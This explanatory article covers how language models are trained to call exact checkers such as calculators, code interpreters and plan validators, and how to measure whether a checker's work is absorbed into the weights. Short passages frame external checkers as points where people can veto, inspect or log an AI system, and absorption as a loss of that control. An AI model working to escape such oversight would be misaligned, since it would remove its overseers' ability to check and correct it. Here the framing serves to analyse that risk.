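# Training language models to call external checkers: whether the checker stays outside, and whether that matters for risk

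## Exact checkers, language models and where the checking happens

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a short piece of text). Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. A model's behavior depends on its weights, the numbers inside the network that are learned in training and stay fixed while people use the model. An exact checker is a program, such as a calculator, code interpreter or proof checker, that computes or verifies by fixed rules. Developers now combine the two in tool-integrated reasoning. Partway through an answer, the model writes a query to the checker, the result is added to the model's context (the text it is working from), and the model continues from there. Where the checking happens matters for risk because people can inspect or switch off a program outside the network much more easily than a skill inside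 it.

A calculator runs a multiplication procedure on 127 × 82 and returns 10,414 every time. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (Sato, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2, when told to answer with only the integer, gave 10,314, although it had been right on every product of two numbers up to 126. The wrong answer is also what you get by adding the partial products 254 and 10,160 and forgetting to carry the 1. So the weights hold something that behaves very much like multiplication over a wide range but can still fail, and nothing in the output marks the error.

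Room to write out the working helps a great deal. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, gave models multiplications of much longer numbers and told them to use no tools. GPT-5 got 14.2% exactly right on its minimal reasoning setting and 97.8% on its maximal one, where it spent about 8,700 tokens per problem. (The researchers could not rule out a hidden calculator on the company's side, so they treat such figures as an upper bound.)

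A calculator takes less computation, though relying on one introduces its own errors. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) had models add pairs of numbers up to 100 digits long. Accuracy fell well below 100% for every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution, which usually computed the sum with a short Python script. Its remaining errors came from skipping the tool or copying the result wrongly.

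A language model and the outside programs it uses form a hybrid system. A single network that does the same work without outside programs is a monolithic system. GPT-5 is monolithic when it does long multiplication in 8,700 tokens of text, because every digit comes from its weights. If it uses a Python interpreter, the model and the interpreter together are a hybrid system.

### The case for an outside verifier

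An influential argument for hybrids comes from research on automated planning, which means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argued that language models can neither plan nor verify plans by themselves, and that engineers should pair them with sound outside verifiers, meaning ones that never pass a wrong plan.

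The theoretical part of the case is that a model takes constant time to produce each token, however hard the question, while some yes-or-no questions in logic have no limit on how long a correct answer can take to find. A model that replies at once therefore can't be working the answer out, and Kambhampati and colleagues think it retrieves something approximately similar from its training data. This argument is weaker for a model that writes thousands of tokens before answering, because each token adds computation.

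In the experiments that make up the rest of the case, only about 12% of GPT-4's plans on average ran without error and reached the goal. In Blocks World, a standard test about stacking blocks, GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 problems. When the experimenters disguised the names of the actions and objects, which makes no difference to a conventional planning program, GPT-4 solved only one. On graph colouring, where no two linked points may share a colour, it was no better at verifying solutions than at finding them. Letting it criticise its own attempts made the results worse, because it passed over correct colourings it had already produced.

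The remedy they proposed, LLM-Modulo, is a loop of generating and testing. The model receives the problem and writes a candidate plan. Outside programs called critics then each test the plan for one kind of fault, such as an action whose preconditions do not hold, a clash in the timeline or an overspent budget. If any of these strict critics finds a fault, a controller gathers the reported faults into a new prompt and the model tries again. The loop outputs a plan only if the plan passes every strict critic's test.

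Soundness depends only on the critics, so a bad model cannot cause a bad plan to be accepted. Whether the loop finds a plan at all depends on the model, since the critics can only test the plans it proposes. The guarantee is also relative to the critics' description of the task, which someone has to write correctly (with help from a language model, in this proposal). In an early test with the plan validator VAL as the critic, GPT-4-era models solved 82% of Blocks World problems within 15 rounds. They solved only about 10% in the version with disguised names, because the model rarely proposed a plausible plan for VAL to accept.

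In *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024), Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues later tested the loop on four kinds of travel and scheduling tasks: planning itineraries within budgets and house rules, planning trips through up to ten cities with limited flights, arranging meetings with friends across a town, and finding free slots in shared calendars. The table shows the share of tasks solved with one direct answer and with up to ten rounds of the loop.

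| Task | GPT-4o, direct | GPT-4o, loop | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, direct | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel itineraries | 8.3% | 23.9% | 4.4% | 25.0% |
| Trips between cities | 3.4% | 40.0% | 39.4% | 47.0% |
| Meetings | 49.1% | 59.8% | 57.1% | 69.5% |
| Calendars | 56.1% | 83.3% | 72.9% | 88.8% |

The critics were the benchmarks' own marking code, and the loop stopped as soon as a plan passed, so the second figure for each model is how often it found a passing plan within ten tries. Some of the improvement came just from the extra tries, and some came from the content of the objections. In the calendar task, a bare message that the time did not work led to consistently lower scores than a message with the specific clash. On the trips, GPT-4o still failed 60% of the time, and in those cases the veto means the user gets no plan instead of a wrong one.

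### What newer models changed

The experimental half of the argument soon became outdated. OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek released reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam (2025) tested these models on the same problems in *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?*. OpenAI's o1-preview solved 587 of the 600 Blocks World tasks, and 317 of the 600 with disguised names, where GPT-4 had solved one.

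Those are small puzzles. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models without tools on 360 new tasks modelled on those of an international planning competition, some with hundreds of blocks and plans of more than a thousand steps. GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, more than the best conventional planner, which solved 234, and it still solved 231 when random strings replaced every name. The unqualified claim that language models cannot plan is therefore now false.

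Nothing inside Gemini 3.1 Pro ensures that a plan is valid, however. That guarantee still comes from VAL, the external checker that Corrêa and colleagues ran on every plan, discarding those that failed. The language models also need clusters of specialised chips and orders of magnitude more energy, while the conventional planners typically finish within seconds on one processor core.

Progress is also uneven across models and tasks. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Google's small Gemini-3-flash averaged 97% on four sets of planning problems by itself, and a method built on PDDL, the standard formal language for such problems, added almost nothing. GPT-5.4 did much worse by itself, but with the method it scored 100% on three of the four sets. Messier planning remains hard. On *TREK* (2026), a travel-planning test, the strongest agent, GPT-5.6, produced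 a fully feasible plan for 46.2% of 533 solvable requests. Its plans were physically executable 86.3% of the time, but they mostly failed to meet the traveller's wishes, including needs that the request only implied. Exact checkers are also hard to use here, because someone must first turn those wishes into rules.

Kambhampati now accepts that the models work but disputes the explanation of why they do. He told Quanta Magazine, in *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), that they work partly because ordinary software around them often verifies their outputs. For the same article, Quanta asked Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI whether the company had used the proof checker Lean in its May 2026 solution of the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics. Bubeck replied that the model reasons as a human would, and that humans do not use Lean when they reason. Kambhampati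 and Bubeck can both be right about different systems. But a model that answers without using a checker may still have benefited considerably from one during training.

### Two jobs for a checker in training

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is training that reinforces outputs whose final answer an automatic test marks correct. In the account that Kambhampati and colleagues give of DeepSeek's R1, it goes roughly like this:

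1. The developers collect questions whose answers a program can test.
2. The model writes several attempts at each question, each with its working and a separately marked final answer.
3. The program tests the final answer and ignores the working.
4. An update to the weights makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely.
5. The cycle starts again with the updated model, many times over.

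The program in step 3 varies. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists answer checkers, compilers, unit tests (small programs that test other code) and proof checkers as symbolic verifiers, and distinguishes them from learned verifiers, which are neural networks. Only symbolic verifiers are exact checkers.

Here the checker scores the model's answers during training. If the model answers 10,314 to 127 × 82, the checker marks the attempt as a failure, which affects the model only through a small change in its weights. The model never reads the result. Developers can remove the checker after training, and R1 runs without one. Kambhampati and colleagues describe the process as "partially compiling the verifier signal into the generator". They connect it with a remark attributed to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, that intelligence is shifting the testing half of generate-and-test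 into the generating half.

The model can also call a checker during the attempt. For example, it writes a line of code that multiplies 127 by 82, an interpreter runs it, and 10,414 appears in the context before the model commits to an answer. The trajectory is the full record of the attempt, with the model's text, its calls and the returned results. One training run can use checkers in both jobs, and even the same program, which makes the jobs easy to confuse. An examiner rewards right answers however the model reached them, including by arithmetic in the weights, whereas a callable checker lets the model get the right answer without learning the arithmetic.

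The checking can be arranged in three ways. The checker can stay outside the model as a veto, as in LLM-Modulo, where the system returns only answers the checker accepts. The model can absorb the checker, which means learning to produce the checker's results from its weights alone. Or the model can learn to call the checker. It then learns when a query would help, how to write one and how to continue from the result, while the outside program still does the computation. A called checker only advises, because the model can still write something else.

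Risk is easy to assess when an external checker can veto the model's output, or when training has fully absorbed the checker into the model. If language models really could not check their own work, a dangerous agent would need a sound verifier, and whoever ran that verifier could block the agent. If training absorbs the verifier, that control is lost and the result is a monolithic system. A model that has learned to call its checker fits neither case. Its weights alone may be no better at the task than before, but together with a Python interpreter, which is free and easy to get, they may do everything a monolithic system could. Whether this hybrid differs from a monolithic system in a way that matters for risk could depend on the risk in question. For example, a checker that doesn't limit what the system can achieve might still leave a record of queries for an overseer to read.

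### How to measure it

To see which of these has happened, researchers test the same trained model twice. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, set out the bookkeeping for a tool that crops and enlarges parts of an image. That is no exact checker, but the definitions carry over. Tool-free accuracy is the model's score with the tool absent. Tool-available accuracy is its score with the tool on offer, whether or not the model calls it. The tool gap is the difference:

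tool gap = tool-available accuracy − tool-free accuracy

Suppose a model is tested on 100 problems. Before training, it solves 40 without the tool and 50 with the tool available. After training, it solves 60 without the tool and 75 with it available. A company that reported only the score with the tool available would announce a 25-point gain from "learning to use the tool". But the score without the tool also rose by 20 points, so the gap between the two scores grew by 5 points, from 10 to 15.

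The gap equals the gains from offering the tool minus the losses. In the example, the trained model might solve 20 of the 40 problems it fails without the tool, but fail 5 of the 60 it otherwise gets right, for a net gain of 15. Ma and colleagues further split both the gains and the losses by whether the model called the tool, since answers can change when the prompt merely describes one. A gap near zero can mean either that the model now does the checker's work in its weights or that it never learned to benefit from the checker. Only the two accuracies behind the gap can help distinguish these cases.

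Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a model always solves four of ten problems, has a one-in-five chance per attempt of solving each of another four, and never solves the last two. It solves 4.8 problems on average with a single attempt each, so pass@1 is 48%. With eight independent attempts, its chance of solving each of the middle four at least once rises to 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 83%, and pass@8 is about 73%. A sound veto that allows eight attempts can reach that 73%, because it accepts a correct attempt when one appears. Reinforcement learning uses the same occasional successes to make them more frequent. Neither method helps with the last two problems, because the model never produces a correct attempt to accept or reinforce.

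## How a model is trained to call a checker while it reasons

A language model can only write text, so the software around it has to detect each call by an agreed marker, run it and insert the result. Developers first taught models to write these calls by training them to copy examples. Reinforcement learning came later, and it changes which calls a model still makes after training.

### Calculator annotations and program-aided prompts

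*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), which introduced the GSM8K set of grade-school problems, used a simple calculator. The written solutions contained annotations, each with a calculation, an equals sign and the result. The model learned to produce the whole annotation, including the result, as ordinary text. At test time, whenever the model wrote a well-formed annotation, a Python function evaluated the expression and supplied the result in place of the number the model would have written.

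Program-aided prompting needs no training. In *PAL* (2022), the prompt contains a few example problems with solutions written as programs. The model writes a program for the new problem, and a Python interpreter runs it to get the answer. PAL, using Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model of the time, scored 15 percentage points higher on GSM8K than Google's much larger PaLM-540B, which reasoned in text.

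*Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that an interpreter runs a wrong program just as it runs a right one. It therefore doesn't catch mistakes in turning the problem into code. If a shop reduces the price of a coat by 20% and the program multiplies the price by 0.2 instead of 0.8, the interpreter does the multiplication correctly but returns the wrong price.

### Toolformer: keeping the calls that help

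Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, taught a model to call tools from ordinary web text, without people marking where the calls belong. They used GPT-J, an openly available model with 6.7 billion weights, and gave it five tools, including a calculator. Suppose a web page reports that 400 of 1,400 participants, or 29%, passed a test. The method then goes like this:

1. GPT-J receives a few handwritten examples of calculator queries, followed by the web text. For each position in the text, the software reads off how likely GPT-J is to start a query there. It takes up to 20 of the likeliest positions and has GPT-J write up to 10 queries at each. One of these might be 400 / 1400, placed just before "29%".
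2. A short Python script works out every query. This one returns 0.29.
3. A filter measures how much the result helps GPT-J to predict the text that follows, and discards the queries that help too little.
4. The researchers insert the surviving queries and results into the web text and fine-tune GPT-J on it. Fine-tuning means further training of an already trained model, here with the usual objective of predicting the next token.

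This is self-supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning. The training signal comes from the web text. The model never attempts a problem during training, and nothing scores its answers.

The filter in step 3 works with the model's loss. The loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, so it is zero for a token the model was certain of and grows as the token becomes more surprising. For each query, the filter computes

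improvement = min(loss with no query, loss with the query alone) − loss with the query and its result

and keeps the query only if the improvement reaches a threshold. The comparison with the query alone is there because merely writing 400 / 1400 might already make "29%" easier to guess, in which case the calculator deserves no credit. The usual threshold was 1. For the calculator, which yielded few examples, Schick and colleagues lowered it to 0.5.

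For example, if GPT-J gives a single correct token a probability of 0.05 without the result and 0.9 with it, the loss on that token falls from about 3.0 to about 0.1. That improvement of 2.9 passes a threshold of 1, so the filter keeps the query. If GPT-J already gives the token a probability of 0.6 without the result, the loss only falls from 0.5 to 0.1. That improvement of 0.4 is below even the calculator's lower threshold, so the filter drops the query even though the calculator was right.

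In general, a threshold of 1 means that the result must multiply the token's probability by at least 2.7. No query can do that if the model already gives the right token more than 37%. (The real filter averages over the next five tokens with declining weights, and the first counts for a third. If the result helps with that token only, the 2.9 shrinks to 0.96, which is enough for the calculator's threshold but just misses the usual one.)

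So the filter keeps only calls whose results improve on the model's own prediction. If a model with better arithmetic went through the same procedure, fewer calculator calls would survive, because their results would add less. The filter also measures whether a result helps prediction, which is not quite the same as whether it is relevant. For an advertisement that promised a "fast train to success", a search for those words returned an unrelated passage about a 1971 pop single, but the passage still scored 0.92.

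The table shows the percentage of problems solved on three sets of simple word problems. The results come from 2023 models that are tiny by current standards, so they are of historical interest.

| Test | GPT-J | Toolformer, calls disabled | Toolformer | GPT-3 (175 billion weights) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASDiv | 7.5 | 14.8 | 40.4 | 14.0 |
| SVAMP | 5.2 | 6.3 | 29.4 | 10.0 |
| MAWPS | 9.9 | 15.0 | 44.0 | 19.8 |

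Disabling Toolformer's calculator calls lowered its scores by 23 to 29 points, so most of its skill depended on the calculator. But even with its calls disabled, Toolformer did clearly better than GPT-J on two of the tests. Schick and colleagues suspect that it learned some arithmetic from the fine-tuning text, which contained many calculations and their results.

Toolformer called the calculator on 97.9% of these problems, partly because the researchers had it start a call whenever the opening marker was among its ten most likely next tokens. Its calls were more selective under the normal rule, which always takes the most likely token. On a test of factual knowledge, where it mostly used a question-answering tool, it made calls for 40.3% of the items. It got 44.3% of the remaining items right without a call, compared with 34.9% of all items when calls were disabled. It had learned to make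 calls where its own predictions were weak, as one would expect from the filter.

Schick and colleagues repeated the experiment with four smaller models. Below about 775 million weights, the tools made almost no difference, except for a search engine that was easy to use. Larger models were better both at solving problems alone and at using the tools, so the largest model, with 6.7 billion weights, still did much better with the tools than without them.

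The method had two serious limits. It was wasteful, since more than a million documents produced only a few thousand useful calculator queries. It also sampled each query separately, so the training data had no examples of one result leading to the next query, and the model could learn to fetch a number in the middle of a sentence but not to use the calculator to work through a problem.

### Imitating whole solutions

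In *ToRA*, Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023) trained models on complete trajectories instead. They had GPT-4 solve problems from GSM8K and from MATH, a harder set of competition problems, by alternating between explanation, program and program output. They kept about 16,000 solutions with correct answers and fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 and Code Llama models to imitate them. The loss covered the explanations and programs but not the outputs, because an interpreter would supply those.

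One example solution per problem shows a model few of the solutions that could work, so Gou and colleagues had the fine-tuned models write 64 new solutions to each problem. They kept the correct ones, had a larger model repair some of the others from partway through, and trained again on the enlarged set. A Code Llama model with 34 billion weights reached 50.8% on MATH, compared with GPT-4's 42.5% in plain text and 51.8% with programs.

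The student performed nearly as well as its teacher, GPT-4. But a model trained by imitation learns to call the interpreter where GPT-4 would have called it, which may not be where a call would help the student.

### Reinforcement learning with a tool in the loop

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards doesn't need the teacher's solutions, because the model learns from its own attempts. When the model can use a tool, it can write either text or code. Text is added to the context. Code runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no harm, and the sandbox returns the printed output or an error message as an observation. The model then continues until it gives a final answer or runs out of turns.

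Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleTIR*, give a clear formal statement of the training step. For each problem the model makes a group of attempts, and each attempt gets a score called an advantage:

advantage = (reward of the attempt − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Dividing by the standard deviation puts easy and hard problems on a similar scale. Leaving aside some safeguards that limit the size of each step, the update is then

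change in the weights ∝ sum over all tokens of mask × advantage × gradient of log(probability of the token)

The gradient is the direction of weight change that makes the model more likely to write that token. The weights move in that direction if the advantage is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative. The mask is 1 for every token the model wrote and 0 for every token that came from the sandbox.

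The sandbox's tokens are masked because the model did not generate them, so it should not be rewarded or penalised for them. *ToRL* (Li, Zou and Liu, 2025) reports that masking also makes training more stable, because it keeps the model from memorising particular outputs.

The mask also removes the most direct way for a model to absorb its checker's work into its weights. Suppose the model writes code that multiplies 127 by 82, and the interpreter returns 10,414. Without the mask, a successful attempt would train the model to predict 10,414 at that point, and with enough examples it might learn some multiplication, as Toolformer apparently did. With the mask, training reinforces only the text the model writes, such as the query and any later step that copies 10,414 into the answer. The model could still learn arithmetic in other ways, because it may also do calculations in its own text, which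 the mask does not cover.

This reward doesn't depend on whether the model calls the checker, so training makes calls more common only if they lead to right answers more often. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem, four with calls and four without. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. In the first group below, three of the four attempts with calls succeed, but only one of the four without. In the second group, three of the four succeed either way.

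| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers with calls | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Right answers without calls | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Mean reward | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Standard deviation | 0.5 | 0.43 |
| Advantage of a right answer | +1 | +0.58 |
| Advantage of a wrong answer | −1 | −1.73 |
| Total advantage with calls | +2 | 0 |
| Total advantage without calls | −2 | 0 |

The first group pushes the model toward calling. The second still favours right answers over wrong ones, but gives no net push toward or away from calling. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. With only eight attempts, one style will often score higher by chance even when both are equally good, but these differences should largely cancel over thousands of groups.

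Toolformer's filter and this reward therefore both favour a call only if it beats what the model would do without it. The filter makes that comparison once, before fine-tuning, against the model's immediate guess. Reinforcement learning repeats the comparison throughout training with the current weights, and the alternative to a call can be a long written calculation. If the model's own arithmetic becomes as reliable as the calculator during training, the reward no longer favours calling it.

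### A small case: Countdown with a calculator

Xu and Wang (2026), in *Learning to Use Tools*, studied this on a puzzle called Countdown, in which the model must combine three or four given numbers, using each exactly once, into an expression that equals a target. They first fine-tuned a model on examples with calculator calls. Where an original solution contained a wrong calculation, they inserted a call with the right value and had a model finish the solution from there. Where the original answer was right, they added a call that confirmed it. They then trained the fine-tuned model with reinforcement learning, using groups of eight attempts and a reward that depended only on the final answer.

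On 1,024 new puzzles, the fine-tuned model with the calculator solved 35.8% on the first attempt. Reinforcement learning raised this to 56.6% after 100 steps, and a variant called DAPO reached 66.0%. DAPO discards groups in which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, which made up 60.7% of groups in this run. The average number of working calls per attempt rose from below one to about one, although the model was not directly rewarded for making calls.

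The calculator added 6 points, since a model trained for the same 100 steps without one solved 50.6% of the puzzles. Xu and Wang put the benefit at roughly 10 points, but they compare 200 steps with the calculator to 100 steps without it. Most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning itself, which mainly made the model more reliable. With 16 attempts per puzzle, the fine-tuned model already solved 73.7% at least once, and the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning raised this only to 74.0%.

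An example from Xu and Wang shows how hard it is to tell what a call contributes. The numbers are 99, 11, 46 and 48, and the target is 44. The model trained without a calculator failed in all 16 attempts, while the one trained with it succeeded in four. In the successful attempt they print, the model works out in its own text that 99 − 11 is 88, that 48 − 46 is 2 and that 88 / 2 is 44. It then sends the whole expression to the calculator, which returns 44. The call confirmed an answer the model had already found. But the advantage applies equally to every token the model wrote, so training rewarded the call as much as the steps that found the answer. A rising number of calls is therefore weak evidence that each call helps.

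### ToRL, ReTool and their successors

Li, Zou and Liu showed in March 2025 that a model can learn to use a code interpreter without worked examples of tool use. They started from the Qwen2.5-Math base models, which had been trained to predict text, much of it mathematical, but not to follow instructions. The prompt asked the model to combine reasoning with programs, and the reward was 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Within 100 training steps, the share of responses containing code rose from 40% to 80%.

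The larger model, with 7 billion weights, scored 43.3% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students. That was 14 points higher than a model trained by reinforcement learning without the tool. But the AIME has only 30 problems a year, and the model answered each one once, so one problem changes the score by more than three points.

Li, Zou and Liu also tried penalizing the model for code that failed to run. This brought no improvement, and they suspect it pushed the model toward code too simple to be useful. Allowing two calls per attempt instead of one added about two points on average. It also slowed training further, when a single call already doubled the time per step.

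A month later, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ReTool*, combined imitation with reinforcement learning. They took written solutions, automatically replaced the manual calculations with code and its output, and kept the solutions that still ended in the right answer. They fine-tuned the model on these solutions, then trained it further with reinforcement learning. A Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion weights reached 67.0% on the 2024 AIME after 400 training steps, compared with 40.0% after more than 1,000 steps of text-only training. By the end of training, the model used code on nearly 98% of the questions, and its responses were about 40% shorter than before reinforcement learning.

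The 27-point difference probably overstates the interpreter's benefit somewhat. Xue and colleagues list another text-only method that brought a Qwen2.5 model of the same size to 50.0%, which suggests that 40.0% was not the best a text-only method could reach.

Models that already reason at length needed a different approach, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen calls that the model makes. In *Discovery and Reinforcement of Tool-Integrated Reasoning Chains via Rollout Trees*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave two of Alibaba's Qwen3 reasoning models a prompt that described the interpreter and a reward for right answers. The models made virtually no calls while reasoning. *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (Heng Lin and Zhongwen Xu, 2025) had proposed a bonus for early calls. This bonus did produce calls, but many were trivial, such as a single print command.

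DART, a method from Li, Xu and colleagues, forces some calls without rewarding the calls themselves. It goes back to points where the model was especially uncertain about how to continue and inserts a hint that ends with the opening of a code block. The model then has to write a program, receives the output and finishes the solution. It makes eight attempts at each problem, two ordinary ones and six that branch off in this way. At the start of training, for 36% of the problems, at least one attempt with code succeeded while all the plain-text attempts failed. This share later rose to about 60%.

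After training, the smaller model no longer needed hints and made about 11 calls per AIME problem. It scored 73.5% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 69.2% for the same model trained with text-only reinforcement learning. This lead of about 4 points is much smaller than ReTool's 27, possibly because a model that writes thousands of tokens of reasoning has less need of an interpreter.

Comparisons between such systems need care. Li, Xu and colleagues also applied ReTool's recipe to Qwen3-8B, and its score on the 2024 AIME fell from 64.2% to 25.4%. Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2026) applied the recipe to the same model in *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter*, and its score rose from 43.8% to 67.5%. The two groups got different scores even before training, so their set-ups must have differed considerably.

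Payoungkhamdee and colleagues mainly asked what good reasoning with an interpreter looks like. They compared three models on a set of symbolic puzzles and had another language model label the behaviour in each response. Qwen3-8B, by far the best of the three, checked its results and worked backward from the goal in at least 96% of its responses. It abandoned a failing approach and tried another in 44%, compared with 9% and 7% for the other two.

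Three models are too few to show that these habits cause success, so the researchers also tried teaching the habits directly. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite ReTool's example solutions to include the habits, then trained models on the new versions. After reinforcement learning, the average score on three mathematics tests rose from 44.7% to 49.5% for one model and from 51.6% to 52.8% for another, but fell from 74.0% to 65.6% for Qwen3-8B. The rewritten examples may have disturbed reasoning that already worked well, since a version of Qwen3-8B without the later training benefited from them in the fine-tuning stage.

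AIME scores have since risen so high that the test barely separates the best systems. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 96.7% on the 2025 AIME for a model with only 4 billion weights and 99.2% for one with 30 billion.

### Why training is unstable

In many of these training runs, the score climbs for a while and then suddenly collapses, sometimes to nearly zero. To find the cause, Xue and colleagues compared two versions of the same training. In one, the model wrote a single response, which could include code, and never continued from the code's output. In the other, it read the output and continued for several turns. The first version trained smoothly and the second collapsed, which suggests that having the tool's output in the context causes the collapse.

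In their explanation, the trouble builds up over several turns. Interpreter output often looks unlike the text the model was trained on. After reading it, the model predicts the next token with less certainty and more often picks tokens to which it gives very low probability. These tokens join the context, so the next turn starts from even more unusual text. In one attempt they examined, the first turn looked normal, low-probability stretches appeared in the second and third, and the fourth was nonsense. The mask cannot prevent this, because it removes the sandbox's tokens from the update but the model still reads them.

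Unlikely tokens also cause very large updates. If there are two possible tokens, with probabilities of 99% and 1%, writing the unlikely one produces a gradient 99 times as large as writing the likely one. When these algorithms reuse an attempt, they also multiply each token's contribution by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when the model wrote it. If training raises a token's probability by 0.001, the ratio is 1.002 if the probability started at 0.5, but 11 if it started at 0.0001. The usual safeguard puts an upper limit on this ratio for successful attempts but not for failed ones.

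If an attempt goes well for three turns but fails in the fourth, the reward is a single negative score, which penalizes the good turns too. Over time, this teaches the model to avoid long exchanges with the tool and answer in a single turn.

To stabilise training, Xue and colleagues discard every attempt that contains a turn with neither a complete piece of code nor a final answer. With this filter, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights reached 50.5% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 22.1% for the text-only baseline. Without the filter, training with several turns did worse than training with no tool. Discarding attempts that contained very unlikely tokens did not stabilise training, so low token probability may be only part of the explanation for the instability.

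Other groups have seen similar breakdowns. *Tool-Aware Optimization with Entropy Guidance for Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that gradient size, the share of valid code and accuracy all swung widely during ordinary training with tools, and again attributes this to tool use changing what the model reads. Cheng and colleagues found that training collapsed quickly when they made four successive updates from each batch of attempts. It was much more stable when they made only one update per batch, so that the model always learned from text its current weights had written. According to *AIR* (2026), when a model makes too many calls in a long training run, its choices become more and more random until it collapses.

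Some collapses have causes other than the tool's output. One of Xu and Wang's Countdown runs broke down after about 30 steps. They attribute this to the division by the group's standard deviation, which can magnify noise when the rewards in a group are nearly equal. They also sampled attempts differently in that run than in the others, so the cause is uncertain. For models that use search engines, *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) lists several more possible causes. One explanation is that successful and failed attempts contain nearly the same calls, so penalising the failures also suppresses the calls that work. Another is that the model's output shrinks to a fixed template, whatever the question.

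*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which tool calls randomly returned a message saying the tool was unavailable. The model coped with occasional failures, but when 10% of calls failed, it learned more slowly and less steadily because fewer attempts succeeded and earned a reward.

A collapsed model may still have the skill it seems to have lost. In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to use software tools over several turns. One model became increasingly likely to write the markers that open a call and end a message, until it wrote almost nothing except an opening marker immediately followed by an end marker. Models trained in this way still did relatively well in tests that used a different format for calls,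 so Hao and colleagues conclude that the broken format was hiding an ability the models still had. Alternating reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on correct examples made training much more stable, but the resulting models did worse when the format or content of the tasks was unfamiliar.

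## What the weights learn during tool training, and what is left without the tool

A model that practises on thousands of problems with a calculator might learn some arithmetic. If it does, it could still solve those problems without the calculator. Scores measured with the calculator can't show whether this has happened.

### What counts as absorbing a checker

A checker has been absorbed to the extent that training with it has taught the model to produce the checker's results using only the model's weights. Results that the model reaches through long written working still count. Absorption is defined over a range of queries, because a model could learn to reproduce a calculator's results for three-digit products but none of its results for thirty-digit ones.

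The most direct test takes the tool away, gives the model the queries that the checker would normally receive, and compares the answers. To find out what the checker added, researchers also need a control: a copy of the same model that practises on the same problems for equally long but never has the tool. Then

absorption = agreement with the checker after training with it − agreement after the same training without it

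Suppose a model answering from its weights gets 30% of a set of multiplications right before training with a calculator and 50% after. If the control, which practices the problems without the calculator, reaches 45%, then 15 of the 20 points are general improvement from practice, and only the other 5 are evidence of absorption.

Many studies measure tool-free accuracy on whole problems instead. This is a looser test, because a model can get better at reading a problem or choosing an approach without getting better at predicting what the checker would return.

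A model can also memorise a tool's documentation, which some researchers call internalising the tool. *TInR* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave each of more than two thousand tools its own token. It trained a model to produce the token from the tool's documentation, to recite the documentation from the token, and to go straight from a user's request to the right call. The trained model no longer needs the documentation in its context, but the outside program still has to do the work, so this is not absorption in the sense used here. For example, a model that has memorised a weather service's query format must still call the service to find out the weather. The tests accordingly score the choice of tool and parameters, not the result. On unfamiliar sets of requests and tools, the model got 26.0% of calls exactly right, compared with 22.0% for the best earlier method.

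### When a control without tools does just as well

Ma and colleagues applied their paired tests to two of Alibaba's vision-language models, Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL, which answer questions about images. Only Qwen3-VL had been trained with the crop-and-enlarge tool before. Both models trained on about 15,000 examples, with a reward that depended only on the final answer. The researchers tested each model with and without the tool at 21 points during training.

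They summarised the results as a tool share. At each test, they measured how far tool-free accuracy had moved from its starting value, and how far the tool gap had moved from its own. They added up the sizes of these movements over the whole run:

tool share = movement of the tool gap ÷ (movement of tool-free accuracy + movement of the tool gap)

The share was 0.30 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.22 for Qwen3-VL, so most of the change also showed up without the tool. The formula leaves out the direction of each change, so 0.22 does not measure how much of Qwen3-VL's progress came from the tool. The gap between that model's accuracy with and without the tool shrank, because accuracy without the tool rose faster.

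Practice on the questions accounts for nearly all of the improvement in tool-free accuracy. Ma and colleagues also trained both models in the same way without any tool, and these controls ended with a tool-free accuracy of 64.4% and 67.8%, compared with 63.6% and 68.1% for the models trained with the tool. Absorption would also raise tool-free accuracy and shrink the gap, but this comparison gives no sign that the weights took over the tool's work.

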